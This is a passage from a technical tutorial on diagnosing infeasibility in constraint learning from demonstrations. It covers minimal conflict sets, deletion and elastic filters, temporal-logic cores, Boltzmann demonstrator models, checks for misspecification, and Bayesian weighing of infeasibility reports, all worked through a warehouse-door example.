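Adding the three bounds gives $x_A+x_B+x_C\le0$, which contradicts the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. In the certificate, each prohibition has a multiplier of 1.

These four conditions form a minimal conflict, a group of constraints that cannot all hold together, although dropping any one lets the rest hold. Without the bound on A, the robot can go through A, and likewise for B and C. Without the sum constraint, all three probabilities can be zero and the robot stays where it is. Optimisation researchers call such a group an irreducible infeasible subsystem.

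The conditions with non-zero weights in a certificate always conflict, but the group may be larger than necessary. Chinneck (2007), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, gives a test for linear inequalities: a group of p is minimal exactly when every weight is positive and p − 1 of the rows of coefficients are linearly independent. The doors pass, with four conditions and three independent rows. (Only the half of the equation that requires a sum of at least 1 counts.)

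### The deletion method

The deletion filter, which Chinneck and Dravnieks published in 1991, finds a minimal conflict by dropping each constraint in turn and rerunning the planner. If there is still no plan, the constraint stays out permanently; otherwise it goes back in. The filter proceeds as follows on the warehouse problem with an irrelevant speed limit added.

| Condition dropped | Result | Decision |
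|---|---|---|
| Speed limit in the hall | Still no plan | Leave out |
| Door A forbidden | Route through A | Put back |
| Door B forbidden | Route through B | Put back |
| Door C forbidden | Route through C | Put back |
| Robot must take one of the doors | Robot stays where it is | Put back |

The remaining set is infeasible at every stage, so the final set is too. Each constraint in the final set was put back because the others remaining at that point allowed a plan. Later deletions cannot rule out that plan, because they only remove constraints, so dropping any one constraint from the final set makes the rest feasible.

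If there are several minimal conflicts, the filter finds only one. According to Chinneck, it finds the one whose first member comes last in testing order. This suggests testing the learned constraints first and the independently confirmed hazards, measured dynamics and task requirements last. If these confirmed conditions alone rule out every plan, the filter removes all the learned constraints, and the result shows that the task is unsafe. If a learned constraint remains, the confirmed conditions alone allow at least one plan.

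The filter needs one feasibility test per constraint. The additive method starts from an empty set and adds constraints until no plan satisfies them all. The last one added belongs to a minimal conflict, so the method keeps it and starts again. This can take far fewer tests than the filter when the conflict is small and its constraints are added early. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), an optimisation software package, includes both methods.

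Both methods also assume that the solver can determine whether a plan exists, and Chinneck considers this reasonable only for linear programs. With a nonlinear solver that may fail to find an existing plan, the filter returns what he calls a minimal intractable subsystem, a minimal group of constraints that the solver cannot handle with the settings used.

### The elastic method

The elastic method lets constraints stretch and finds the smallest total amount of stretching that produces a plan. For the doors, each prohibition gets a variable $e_i\ge0$ that measures its violation:

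$$\min\ e_A+e_B+e_C\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i\le e_i\ \text{ for each door},\qquad x_A+x_B+x_C=1.$$

Adding the bounds gives $e_A+e_B+e_C\ge1$, so the minimum sum is 1. The solver can assign all of it to A, B or C, or split it among them. The minimum measures the size of the conflict but does not single out a door. Learners also use slack variables to handle imperfect demonstrations, but there the variables relax the learning problem rather than the planning problem.

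The diagnosis depends on which constraints the program can relax. *Faster Maximum Feasible Subsystem Solutions for Dense Constraint Matrices* (2021) explains that the standard elastic program relaxes general constraints but keeps limits on single variables fixed. If a programmer enters "door A forbidden" as an upper limit on $x_A$, and enters the other prohibitions the same way, the program can relax only the constraint on the sum of the probabilities. The solver would then set all three probabilities to zero, and the output would show the requirement to make the trip as the source of the conflict.

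The result also depends on the choice of measure. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the shortest straight-line shift of the constraints that makes the problem feasible, and recommends that designers relax the constraints in that direction. For the doors, this shift raises each limit from 0 to 1/3. The split is even because the method minimizes straight-line distance, so it isn't evidence that all three doors are partly open.

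A small total violation can also involve many constraints. Chinneck reports a test problem in which removing one constraint restored feasibility, while the standard elastic program's solution violated 212. To get a shorter list, the elastic filter makes each stretched constraint rigid again and re-solves the program until it has no solution. The constraints it has made rigid then contain at least one minimal conflict, which the deletion filter can extract.

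### Tracing each constraint to its origin

The four conditions in the warehouse conflict look alike to the solver. They look different once the software records where each one came from.

| Condition | Origin | Recorded evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Door A forbidden | Task 1: the person passed up A at a cost of 10 and took C at 16 | The person used A in task 2, with the forklift at C |
| Door B forbidden | Both tasks: the person passed up B at 12 and took another door at 16 | None |
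| Door C forbidden | Task 2: the person passed up C at 10 and took A at 16 | The person used C in task 1, with the forklift at A |
| Robot must take one of the doors | The new task | None |

The demonstrations support reopening A when the forklift is at C, and reopening C when the forklift is at A. They don't support reopening either door at all times, and nothing in them supports reopening B.

Without this record, a planner could pick the wrong door. If it minimises the total violation and breaks ties by task cost, it will choose B whenever B has the lowest task cost, even though B is the only door that is really closed. Chinneck describes solvers that accept a different weight for each constraint or protect some from removal. If a violation at B counts 10 and one at A or C counts 1, the minimum total is still 1, but choosing B no longer achieves it. The choice between A and C depends on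 where the forklift is, which the weights don't include.

Knowing where each prohibition came from also helps when the planner has to satisfy every plausible constraint at once. If the robot knows that either the carpet or the inner door is off limits, but not both, the minimal conflict still contains both prohibitions, even though they come from mutually exclusive hypotheses. When no single plausible constraint contains all the prohibitions in a conflict, the conflict comes at least partly from uncertainty about the rule.

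A neural network constraint is harder to trace because the planner treats it as one condition, so a minimal conflict can only include or omit the whole network. Splitting its forbidden region into grid cells, with one condition per cell, would let an engineer look up the training data near each cell in the conflict.

### Conflicts in temporal-logic specifications

Roboticists have faced the same problem with handwritten rules. Linear temporal logic expresses requirements over time, such as "always avoid the kitchen" or "keep returning to the porch". Synthesis software turns a list of such requirements into a controller, or reports that none exists.

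In *Unsynthesizable Cores*, Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014) separate two kinds of failure. A specification is unsatisfiable if the robot could not meet it under any behaviour of the environment. It is unrealisable if the environment is allowed to do something that would stop the robot from meeting it. "Follow me" and "avoid the kitchen" are unrealisable together, because the person may walk into the kitchen. For both kinds, Raman and Kress-Gazit look for a core, the temporal-logic version of a minimal conflict. One of their algorithms is the deletion filter, with synthesis software checking at each step whether a controller exists.

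In one of the researchers' examples, a robot on a deck has to visit a porch. It must stay out of the kitchen while it senses a person and out of the living room while it senses a fire. It never senses both at once, so one of the rooms is always open, but the environment can block the robot forever by alternating between the person and the fire. Their earlier tool highlighted the goal and every safety rule, including one about the robot's equipment that was irrelevant to the route. The new algorithm returned only the safety rules that helped keep the robot from the porch. The evidence for the improvement is a handful of worked examples like this one.

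The warehouse would have the same structure if the forklift could move between A and C while the robot was on its way. One door would always be free, but the robot might never get through, so it would be correct to report that no plan can guarantee the trip.

Their faster method translates the rules into a logic puzzle over a fixed number of time steps, and the result can be misleading if that number is too small. In one case, a robot had to cross a building but could not enter one room while it sensed a person. With eight steps or fewer, the core of conflicting constraints contained only the layout of the building, because the robot could not have reached the goal in time even with the room open. The core included the rule about the room only when the method used nine or more steps.

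In *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014) study how to repair a specification by dropping as few requirements as possible. They prove that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case quickly. On random problems with 529 nodes, an exhaustive search finished 137 of 200 within eight hours. Their approximate algorithm finished all 200, taking about 1.9 seconds each on average. Across all problem sizes, wherever both methods finished, its revision was at most 1.333 times the smallest possible size. They also construct cases in which the approximate algorithm does arbitrarily worse.

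One of their own examples has three equally small revisions. A robot has to visit several areas and return to the first while avoiding another. To allow for steering errors at high speed, the planner enlarges the area to avoid, which blocks the way back. The robot could do the whole task at low speed, but the algorithm can only relax the specification, so it doesn't consider driving more slowly.

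### Several conflicts at once

Removing one member of a minimal conflict may not be enough to produce a plan. Suppose each of the three doors leads into its own corridor, and the learner has also forbidden a patch of floor in each corridor. One prohibition from each corridor, together with the requirement to make the trip, forms a minimal conflict, so there are $2^3=8$ minimal conflicts. Reopening door A resolves the four that include that door, but the four that include the patch in its corridor remain. The robot has a route only when both prohibitions in at least one corridor are removed.

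Chinneck therefore recommends repeatedly finding a conflict, repairing it and testing again. Finding the smallest set of constraints whose removal restores feasibility is NP-hard even for linear constraints. For temporal-logic specifications, *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (2021) presents Punch, an algorithm that computes every core, so an engineer can see which rules appear in more than one.

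Each conflict the engineer finds shows only that its conditions cannot all hold, not which of them is false. A conflict contains only conditions already in the planning problem, so the forklift rule cannot appear in one.

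## Testing a demonstrator model that allows for mistakes

The conflict between the three doors depends on assuming that the person always takes the best permitted door. Someone who sometimes takes a worse door by mistake could have produced both recordings even if A and C were open. An engineer who suspects this can switch to a demonstrator model that allows for mistakes. That removes the contradiction, but it would also do so if the person had made no mistakes and the hypothesis class were wrong.

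### How noise hides a contradiction

The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, which is also the noisy demonstrator in Scobee and Sastry's formula. If F is the set of forbidden doors and $c_i$ the task cost of door i, the person takes a permitted door i with probability

$$P(i\mid F,\beta)=\frac{e^{-\beta c_i}}{\sum_{j\notin F}e^{-\beta c_j}}.$$

Suppose only B is forbidden and β is 1. In task 1, door A saves 6 over door C, so the odds in favour of A are $e^6$ to 1, or about 403 to 1. The person took C, which has a probability of about 0.0025. Task 2 is the mirror image, so the joint probability of the two recordings is

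$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{6\beta}}\right)^2,$$

which is 0.0000061 at β = 1 and 0.25 at β = 0. The expression falls as β rises, so a learner that fits β along with the constraint settles on zero. Its best explanation is a person who tosses a coin between A and C.

| Hypothesis | Joint probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No door forbidden | 0.0000047 | 0.054 | 0.11 |
| Only B forbidden | 0.0000061 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
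| Any set that includes A or C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B forbidden, and nobody uses the forklift's door | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row, the forklift rule, is outside the robot's class. It has probability 1 at every β because it leaves only one door open in each task. Within the class, the learner forbids only B. This is the same result as with slack variables, and it carries the same risk that the robot drives into the forklift.

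The evidence for the forklift rule does build up. After n demonstrations in which the forklift blocks the better of the two open doors, the data have probability 1 under the forklift rule and $2^{-n}$ under the coin-tosser, so the likelihood ratio is $2^n$, or about a million after twenty trips. With β fixed at 1, the ratio would grow by a factor of about 404 per trip instead of 2, so fitting β discards most of the evidence. A learner can compute this ratio only if the forklift rule is among its hypotheses. Otherwise, the likelihood of its best hypothesis halves with every trip, which would also happen if the person really did toss a coin.

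### Inspecting the fitted β

The easiest check is to look at the fitted β. A value near zero means that, under the best constraint in the class, the person's choices had nothing to do with cost. That is hard to believe of someone the engineers picked for doing the task well.

Whether a fitted β is too low depends on the units of cost, so the engineer needs a benchmark. The engineer could get one by fitting β to other trips by the same person where the open doors are known. Suppose the person took the lower-cost of two open doors on 95 of 100 such trips, with a cost difference of 6 each time. The fitted β is then $\ln(19)/6$, or about 0.49. A person with that record would take the higher-cost door twice in a row with a probability of $0.05^2$, or 0.25%, which makes a fitted β of zero suspicious. Like the noisy version of Afriat's test, this check needs a noise level from outside the data under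 test.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a warning on the same idea. Their robot learns what a person cares about, not a hard constraint. It scores a trajectory x by a few features, such as the distance from a laptop, and looks for the weights θ that the person gives them:

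$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(x)},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ lists the feature totals. Doubling all the weights and halving β would leave the probabilities unchanged, so they fix the length of θ at 1. The robot keeps a joint probability distribution over 19 weight vectors and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. It raises a flag if, for every weight vector, the most probable β is below a threshold. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated trajectories.

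Twelve people guided a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop.

| Instruction to the person | Feature in the robot's class? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β on the correct weights for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for all weights |
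| The same, from another starting position | No | High β on the laptop weight for those demonstrations that also happened to avoid the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration; the correct weights from all 12 together |

The first two rows came out as hoped. In the third, the laptop acted as a proxy for a feature the robot did not have, so the check did not detect that the class was too small. The demonstrations that ignored the laptop gave a low β, and the full set of 12 gave less confidence than a well-explained set would. In the fourth row, the class was adequate, but the way the feature was defined caused a problem. By the robot's formula, the best trajectory lowers the cup to the table immediately and then slides it along. Most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked like noise.

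Their earlier work, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, applied the idea to corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it moves. Let $u$ be the push, $u^*$ the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, and k the number of dimensions of the push. The estimate is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\left(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\right)}.$$

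Someone who wants the cup closer to the table pushes straight down, so $u$ is close to $u^*$ and $\hat\beta$ is large. Someone who wants the arm further from their body pushes mostly sideways, which may also lower the arm a little. In that case $\hat\beta$ is small because the push was a very inefficient way to lower the arm, and the robot should not conclude that the person cares how close the cup is to the table.

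In recorded corrections by 12 people, $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature being corrected (p = 0.0017). In a second study, 12 people corrected the arm while it learned. When they corrected a feature missing from the model, a robot that discounted pushes with a low $\hat\beta$ ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push (p = 0.001). There was no significant difference when the model included the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that discounted pushes, but did not rate it as significantly better at the task or at understanding what they wanted. The 2020 paper reports the same two studies, so it doesn't replicate them.

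These results show that a low β can reveal that a small hypothesis class is missing a feature. Bobu and colleagues expect the method to get weaker as the class grows, because a richer class is more likely to contain some hypothesis that explains any one input. Detecting a missing feature then takes more demonstrations, and more varied ones.

Two papers try to detect features that demonstrations leave underspecified. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) starts from the observation that these features vary widely between demonstrations, while features that the demonstrators consistently optimise vary little. The robot explains in ordinary language which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a real arm, this recovered the reward better than random questions did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the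 same kind of detection to choose which pairs of options to ask a person about. It assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features.

Both methods look for gaps in the robot's information about the features on its list, which doesn't include the forklift. In the warehouse, the choice between A and C varies from trip to trip, so a variation test would probably misdiagnose the problem as too little information about those doors. A person asked about the doors might well mention the forklift, though.

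### Comparing predictions with behaviour

A posterior predictive check compares the recordings with behaviour simulated from the fitted model:

1. Choose a quantity to compare, such as the share of trips on which the person took the costlier of two permitted doors.
2. Draw a constraint and a value of β from the learner's probability distribution over them.
3. Simulate as many trips as there are recordings, with the same costs and starting points.
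4. Repeat this a few thousand times and count how often the simulated quantity is at least as extreme as the recorded one.

Suppose the forklift always blocks the lower-cost open door, so the person always takes the higher-cost one. Someone choosing by coin toss would do this on all of n trips with probability $2^{-n}$, which is 0.25 for two trips and 0.03 for five. Any positive β makes these choices less likely. Two recorded trips are therefore too few to reject the Boltzmann model at the 5% level, but five are enough.

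The result depends on the quantity chosen in the first step. Suppose the forklift blocks the cheaper door on half of the trips and the costlier door on the other half. The person then takes the costlier door exactly half of the time, as a coin-tosser would on average, so the model passes the check. A better quantity is the number of trips on which the person used the blocked door. That number is zero, which a coin-tosser would again achieve only with probability $2^{-n}$. To find the missing rule this way, an engineer has to suspect that the forklift matters, and the recordings have to include its position.

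The check can also be too strict. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that standard demonstrator models are so simple that data from people differ observably from data simulated with them. With enough recordings, some predictive check will probably reject any of these models, so the engineer has to ask whether the mismatch affects the constraint.

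A predictive check uses the same recordings to fit and test the model, which favours the model. Held-out scoring avoids this. The engineer sets aside some demonstrations, fits the constraint and β to the rest, and records the probability that the fitted model gives to the held-out ones. The engineer repeats this until each demonstration has been held out once, then adds the logarithms of these probabilities to get a total score. Holding out whole tasks is best, since steps from the same trip share the same forklift position.

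In the two door recordings, the constraints learned from task 1 failed the replay test on task 2, so they give the person's choice of A there a probability of zero. A more cautious learner, which starts with equal weight on all eight hypotheses and averages over them, gives that choice a probability of about 0.00001 with β fixed at 1, and only 0.15 even with β at 0. A blind guess among the three doors would give it 0.33, so what the learner inferred from task 1 made its prediction for task 2 worse than guessing.

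### Fitting rival demonstrator models

A bad score shows that something in the model is wrong, but not whether it is the class or the demonstrator model, because the prediction depends on both. To separate their effects, the engineer can fit several demonstrator models with each of several classes and compare the scores. For the doors, the joint probabilities of the two recordings are as follows.

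| Constraint | Person takes the cheapest permitted door | Person chooses at random | Person takes the costliest permitted door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B closed | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B closed, and nobody uses the forklift's door | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The right-hand column describes the person from the earlier example who takes detours to talk to a colleague. For that demonstrator, a fixed rule explains the recordings as well as the forklift rule does, and more trips of the same kind would not distinguish the two rules. A trip without the forklift would distinguish them if the demonstrator otherwise minimised cost, because that person would take the lower-cost door, whereas the person who likes detours would take the higher-cost door.

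The tie is a small case of a general problem that arises when a learner infers both a reward and a demonstrator model from the same behaviour. According to Skalse and Abate (2024) in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that preferring the simplest combined explanation does not solve this problem, because it always allows degenerate solutions. For example, a person who maximises a reward behaves identically to one who minimises its negative, and the two descriptions are similar in length.

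So a poor fit alone cannot show whether the class or the demonstrator model is wrong. Bobu and colleagues say their method likewise can't tell a missing feature from a person who doesn't follow the Boltzmann model. Some information about the demonstrator has to come from elsewhere, such as the trips with known open doors that gave the benchmark for β.

Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which Chan and colleagues built demonstrator models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models could cause large errors in the learned reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Skalse and Abate also cite Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn the demonstrator model from data in a separate step and ran into significant practical difficulties.

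### Wrong models that fit well

All of these checks look for a poor fit. A wrong demonstrator model can also fit perfectly and lead to a wrong constraint, and Skalse and Abate's work on rewards describes when this happens. They treat a demonstrator model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. Let f be the model that the learner assumes and g the way the demonstrator really behaves. In Skalse and Abate (2024), *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

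- Whenever $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, the distance between the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most ε.
- Whenever $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, the distance between them is also at most ε.
- Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too.
- f and g are not the same.

The first condition requires a learner that assumes f to infer a reward within ε of the true reward when the demonstrator follows g. The second requires the same accuracy when the demonstrator does follow f. Skalse and Abate's distance between rewards ranges from 0 to 1, and it is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

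The third condition determines whether the checks can detect an error. The warehouse recordings fail this condition if the learner assumes that the person always takes the best permitted door, which is why the consistent set was empty. Under the Boltzmann model, any finite set of trips through open doors is possible, so the failure shows up only as a poor fit. If the third condition holds but the first does not, the learner fits the data perfectly but still gets the wrong answer.

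For learners that only need to rank policies correctly, Skalse and Abate worked out in 2023 exactly which errors are harmless. Suppose f identifies the ranking when it is correct. Then it tolerates g exactly when g behaves as f would for another reward with the same ranking. They also proved that two rewards have the same ranking only if one can turn into the other through three kinds of change:

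- multiplying the reward by a positive number;
- potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from s to s′, for any function Φ of the state;
- shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average.

By this test, a wrong β does no harm when the learner is learning a reward. A demonstrator with twice the assumed β behaves as the model predicts for a reward twice as large, and doubling a reward doesn't change any rankings.

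A constraint learner doesn't have this freedom, because it takes the task cost as given. Suppose no door is closed and the person's true β is 0.1. In task 1 this person takes door C 23% of the time. If the learner assumes that β is 1, a single trip through C makes "A and B are forbidden" 459 times as likely as "no door is forbidden". With the correct β, the ratio would be 4.3. The false constraint gives the recorded trip a probability of 1, so the error can't be detected from the fit. A planner that later needs A or B will report infeasibility because of one careless choice.

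Skalse and Abate's 2024 analysis suggests that even in reward learning, very mild misspecification of the demonstrator model can lead to very large errors in the learned reward. This is a mathematical result about what can happen, so it doesn't establish how often real demonstrators cause errors that large.

This can happen when the robot is wrong about which options the demonstrator considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) simulates such a case on a grid with lava and a goal. The best trajectory avoided the lava and did not end at the goal. The simulated person thought the trip had to end at the goal and considered only trajectories that did, the best of which was long and crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered the lava-free trajectory and rejected it. Its belief about the reward was badly wrong, and also less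 certain than it would have been with the right set of options. The policy it chose earned 0.666 less true reward than the one it would have chosen with the right set. In the paper's trials with random sets of options, the median loss was zero.

Freedman and colleagues note that the opposite mistake is easy to detect. If the person chooses an option that the robot's model treated as unavailable, the robot has observed a supposedly impossible event and should fall back on a safe policy.

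In the warehouse, the same error could produce a false prohibition. Suppose a stack of pallets hides door A, so the person doesn't know it is there. Door B is closed, and the person takes door C on every trip, even when A would be the better route. The constraint "A and B are forbidden" gives all these trips a probability of 1 at any β. Because the person overlooks the same door every time, the fitted β doesn't reveal the error, simulated trips match the recorded ones, and the held-out scores are perfect. When a new task can only use door A, the planner reports that the task is infeasible.

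### Learning from imperfect experts

Recent work replaces the assumption of an optimal demonstrator with a limit on how far from optimal the demonstrator can be. In Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, each demonstrator k comes with a declared bound $\epsilon^k$ on the reward that their policy loses compared with the best one. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds:

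$$\mathcal R(\mathcal D)=\bigcap_{k}\big\{r:\ \text{demonstrator } k \text{ loses at most } \epsilon^k \text{ under } r\big\}.$$

Like the consistent set, this set can only shrink as more demonstrators are added. If the bounds are correct and the demonstrators cover enough of the possible behaviour, the set comes close to the rewards that explain an optimal demonstrator, even if none of the actual demonstrators is near-optimal. The paper also constructs cases in which a maximum-entropy estimator, a relative of the Boltzmann model, keeps a fixed error no matter how small the set-based method's error bound becomes. Such estimators tend to give high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it isn't optimal.

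In the door example, a declared bound on excess cost keeps the warning that a fitted β removes. If only B is closed, each of the person's trips cost 6 more than necessary. With a bound below 6, no hypothesis in the class fits and the learner has to stop. With a bound of 6 or more, "only B forbidden" and "no door forbidden" both fit. The smallest bound that allows a fit therefore measures the problem in units that people can judge, since they can ask whether this person would really have accepted a cost of 16 when a door at 10 was open. This works because the task cost is fixed. In the reward-learning version, the set of rewards that fit always contains a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal, so the set never becomes empty and gives no such warning.

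*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case in which the assumed β is wrong. The learner chooses the environments in which the expert demonstrates, and the paper bounds the loss when the learned reward is used in other environments. If the expert doesn't match the assumed model, the guarantees still hold, with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. This is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's conclusion, but it concerns the performance of the resulting policy rather than the distance between the learned reward and the true one. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the warehouse, if only B were closed, the person would be suboptimal by 6 per trip, which is the whole difference between the two open doors. A guarantee with an error proportional to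 that would be little help in choosing between them.

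## Weighing infeasibility as evidence

A wrong model can fit its demonstrations perfectly, as in the example of the door hidden by pallets, so the error may first show up when the model rules out every plan for a new task. The engineer then has to decide how much the lack of a plan counts against the model. Bayes' rule gives an answer, but some of the probabilities it needs are hard to obtain.

### Three explanations for a missing plan

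Suppose the engineer has ruled out a planner failure and a mismatch between the robot's body and the demonstrator's. Suppose also that the planner accepts only robust plans. Three explanations remain:

- The model is right and the task is feasible, but the consistent set is too wide for a robust plan.
- The model is right and the task is unsafe.
- The model is wrong, in its hypothesis class or in its assumptions about the demonstrator.

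If I stands for the planner's report of infeasibility, the probability of explanation $H_i$ after the report is

$$P(H_i\mid I)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(I\mid H_i)}{\sum_k P(H_k)\,P(I\mid H_k)}.$$

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of infeasibility | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right model, feasible task | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.0375 | 22% |
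| Right model, unsafe task | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 30% |
| Wrong model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 48% |

The infeasibility report raises the probability of a wrong model from 20% to 48%, but a right model is still slightly more likely. If the planner had found a plan, the probability would have dropped to 14%.

The 48% is not the probability that the task is safe, because a task can be unsafe even when the model is wrong. The table doesn't separate safe tasks from unsafe ones in that case.

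### Why an unsafe task never gets a robust plan

The probability of 1 for unsafe tasks follows from the definition of a robust plan. If the model is right, the true constraint θ* belongs to the consistent set, so a robust plan has to satisfy it. If the task is unsafe, no policy does:

$$\theta^*\in\Theta_D\ \text{ and }\ \Pi(\theta^*)=\varnothing\quad\Rightarrow\quad\bigcap_{\theta\in\Theta_D}\Pi(\theta)\subseteq\Pi(\theta^*)=\varnothing.$$

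For other planners, the value can be below 1. A planner that uses a single learned constraint may pick one that is more permissive than the true constraint, and then return a plan for an unsafe task. A learner that keeps only the most probable constraints may discard the true one. The argument also fails when the model is wrong, as in the example of the crates on the shelf.

### Adding the replay test

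Suppose the replay test fails with probability 0.02 when the model is right, whether or not the task is safe, and with probability 0.50 when the model is wrong. If the test fails, the products for a right model with a safe task, a right model with an unsafe task, and a wrong model become 0.00075, 0.001 and 0.04, and the posteriors become 2%, 2% and 96%. If the test passes, the posteriors are 29%, 39% and 32%, so an unsafe task becomes the most probable explanation.

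This calculation assumes that the two results are independent given the explanation, so once we know which explanation is true, the replay result doesn't change the probability of infeasibility. *Robots That Know What to Ask* makes a similar assumption about a task's features and lists it as a limitation, because features are often correlated.

A software fault could break the independence assumption. Suppose that in 2% of runs with a right model, a late processing stage adds a false prohibition that both contradicts the demonstrations and blocks the new task. For feasible tasks, the two results then occur together in 2% of runs instead of the 0.1% expected under independence, which lowers the probability that the model is wrong from 96% to 71%. Running the replay test stage by stage would expose such a fault.

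The 0.50 also applies only to methods that can learn constraints their own demonstrations violate, such as a neural network with a threshold. Under strict inference with deterministic dynamics, the replay test always passes, even if the model is wrong, so a pass leaves the probability of a wrong model at 48%.

A second infeasible task would raise the probability of a wrong model from 48% to 77% if the two results were independent given whether the model is right. But both results come from the same consistent set, and a set that is too wide for one task is probably too wide for similar ones. If the second result follows automatically from the first, the probability stays at 48%.

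### When the conclusion reverses

The next table uses the same probabilities of infeasibility and replay failure as the example and changes only the priors, which are listed in the same order as before. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Situation and priors | Right model, feasible task | Right model, unsafe task | Wrong model | Wrong model if the replay test also fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
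| Original example (0.75, 0.05, 0.20) | 22% | 30% | 48% | 96% |
| Model with a long record of success (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 39% | 43% | 17% | 84% |
| Many unsafe requests (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 10% | 65% | 26% | 90% |
| New, untested model (0.45, 0.05, 0.50) | 8% | 18% | 73% | 99% |

If the prior for a wrong model is 0.20, an unsafe task becomes the more likely explanation once its own prior exceeds 0.08. If the prior for an unsafe task exceeds about 0.29, right models produce infeasible results more than 40% of the time (compared with 11% in the original example), which is more often than wrong models do. Infeasibility then becomes evidence in favour of the model and lowers the probability that it is wrong below 20%.

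The priors matter much less after a failed replay test. If the prior probability of an unsafe task is 5%, infeasibility alone makes a wrong model more likely than not only when the prior for a wrong model is at least about 22%. If the replay test fails as well, a prior of about 1% is enough.

### Estimating the false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate is the probability of infeasibility when the model is right and the task is feasible, which was 0.05 in the example. An engineer can estimate it by simulation, because the model specifies how demonstrators behave:

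1. Draw a constraint from the prior over the hypothesis class.
2. Simulate a demonstrator who obeys the demonstrator model under that constraint, with as many demonstrations as the real robot had.
3. Draw a new task and check that it is feasible under the drawn constraint. If not, set it aside.
4. Run the whole pipeline on the simulated demonstrations, including any merging and safety margins, and record whether it reports the new task as infeasible.

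If 6 of 200 feasible tasks come out as infeasible, the estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 6%. Using 3% in the example gives a 52% probability of a wrong model. The ends of the interval give 58% and 46%, so 200 runs are enough for this purpose.

The tasks set aside in step 3 are also useful. They are unsafe under the drawn constraint, so a robust planner should find no plan for any of them. If it finds one, the software has a fault or the learner has lost the true constraint.

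Statisticians use a similar procedure, called simulation-based calibration, to check Bayesian software. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes the steps: draw parameters from the prior, simulate data from them, fit the model to the data and compare the result with the drawn parameters. The repeated fitting takes a lot of computing. At 17 seconds per fit, roughly the time for the bartending arm, 200 fits would take about an hour before any planning.

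*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) presents the method as a check within an assumed joint distribution of parameters and data. A good result therefore shows that the software does what the model implies, not that the model is true. The false-alarm simulation has the same limit, because its simulated demonstrators never avoid a hazard that the model leaves out, such as a forklift.

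The 3% is also an average over the whole prior. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) argue that once the data are in, inference needs to work for those particular data, and they propose a version of the check that tests this. The same concern applies to a robot whose demonstrations happen to be uninformative. Suppose 20 of the 200 simulated runs left a guaranteed-safe set as small as the real robot's, and five of the six false alarms came from those 20. The relevant false-alarm rate is then closer to 25%, which lowers the probability of a wrong model in the example to 25%. However, a small guaranteed-safe set probably also makes infeasibility more common when the model is wrong, so the engineer would have to re-estimate the 0.40 for similar cases.

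Running several tests makes a false alarm more likely. If five independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024) address this in a general statistical setting in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, where one example combines 303 tests. They run every test on data sets simulated from the model, record the smallest p-value from each, and compare the smallest p-value from the real data with those. This accounts for correlations between the tests. An engineer could do the same with graded results such as the fitted β or the amount of slack. For yes-or-no results, the engineer could count how often infeasibility and a failed replay test occur in the same simulated run, which avoids assuming that they are independent.

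### Estimating the detection rate

The detection rate is the probability of infeasibility when the model is wrong, which was 0.40 in the example. It is harder to estimate because a model can be wrong in many ways, with different effects on planning. The missing forklift rule can close every door. A missing forbidden stretch of shelf closes nothing and leads to an unsafe plan. The overall rate is an average over kinds of error k, weighted by how common they are:

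$$P(I\mid\text{wrong})=\sum_k P(k\mid\text{wrong})\,P(I\mid k).$$

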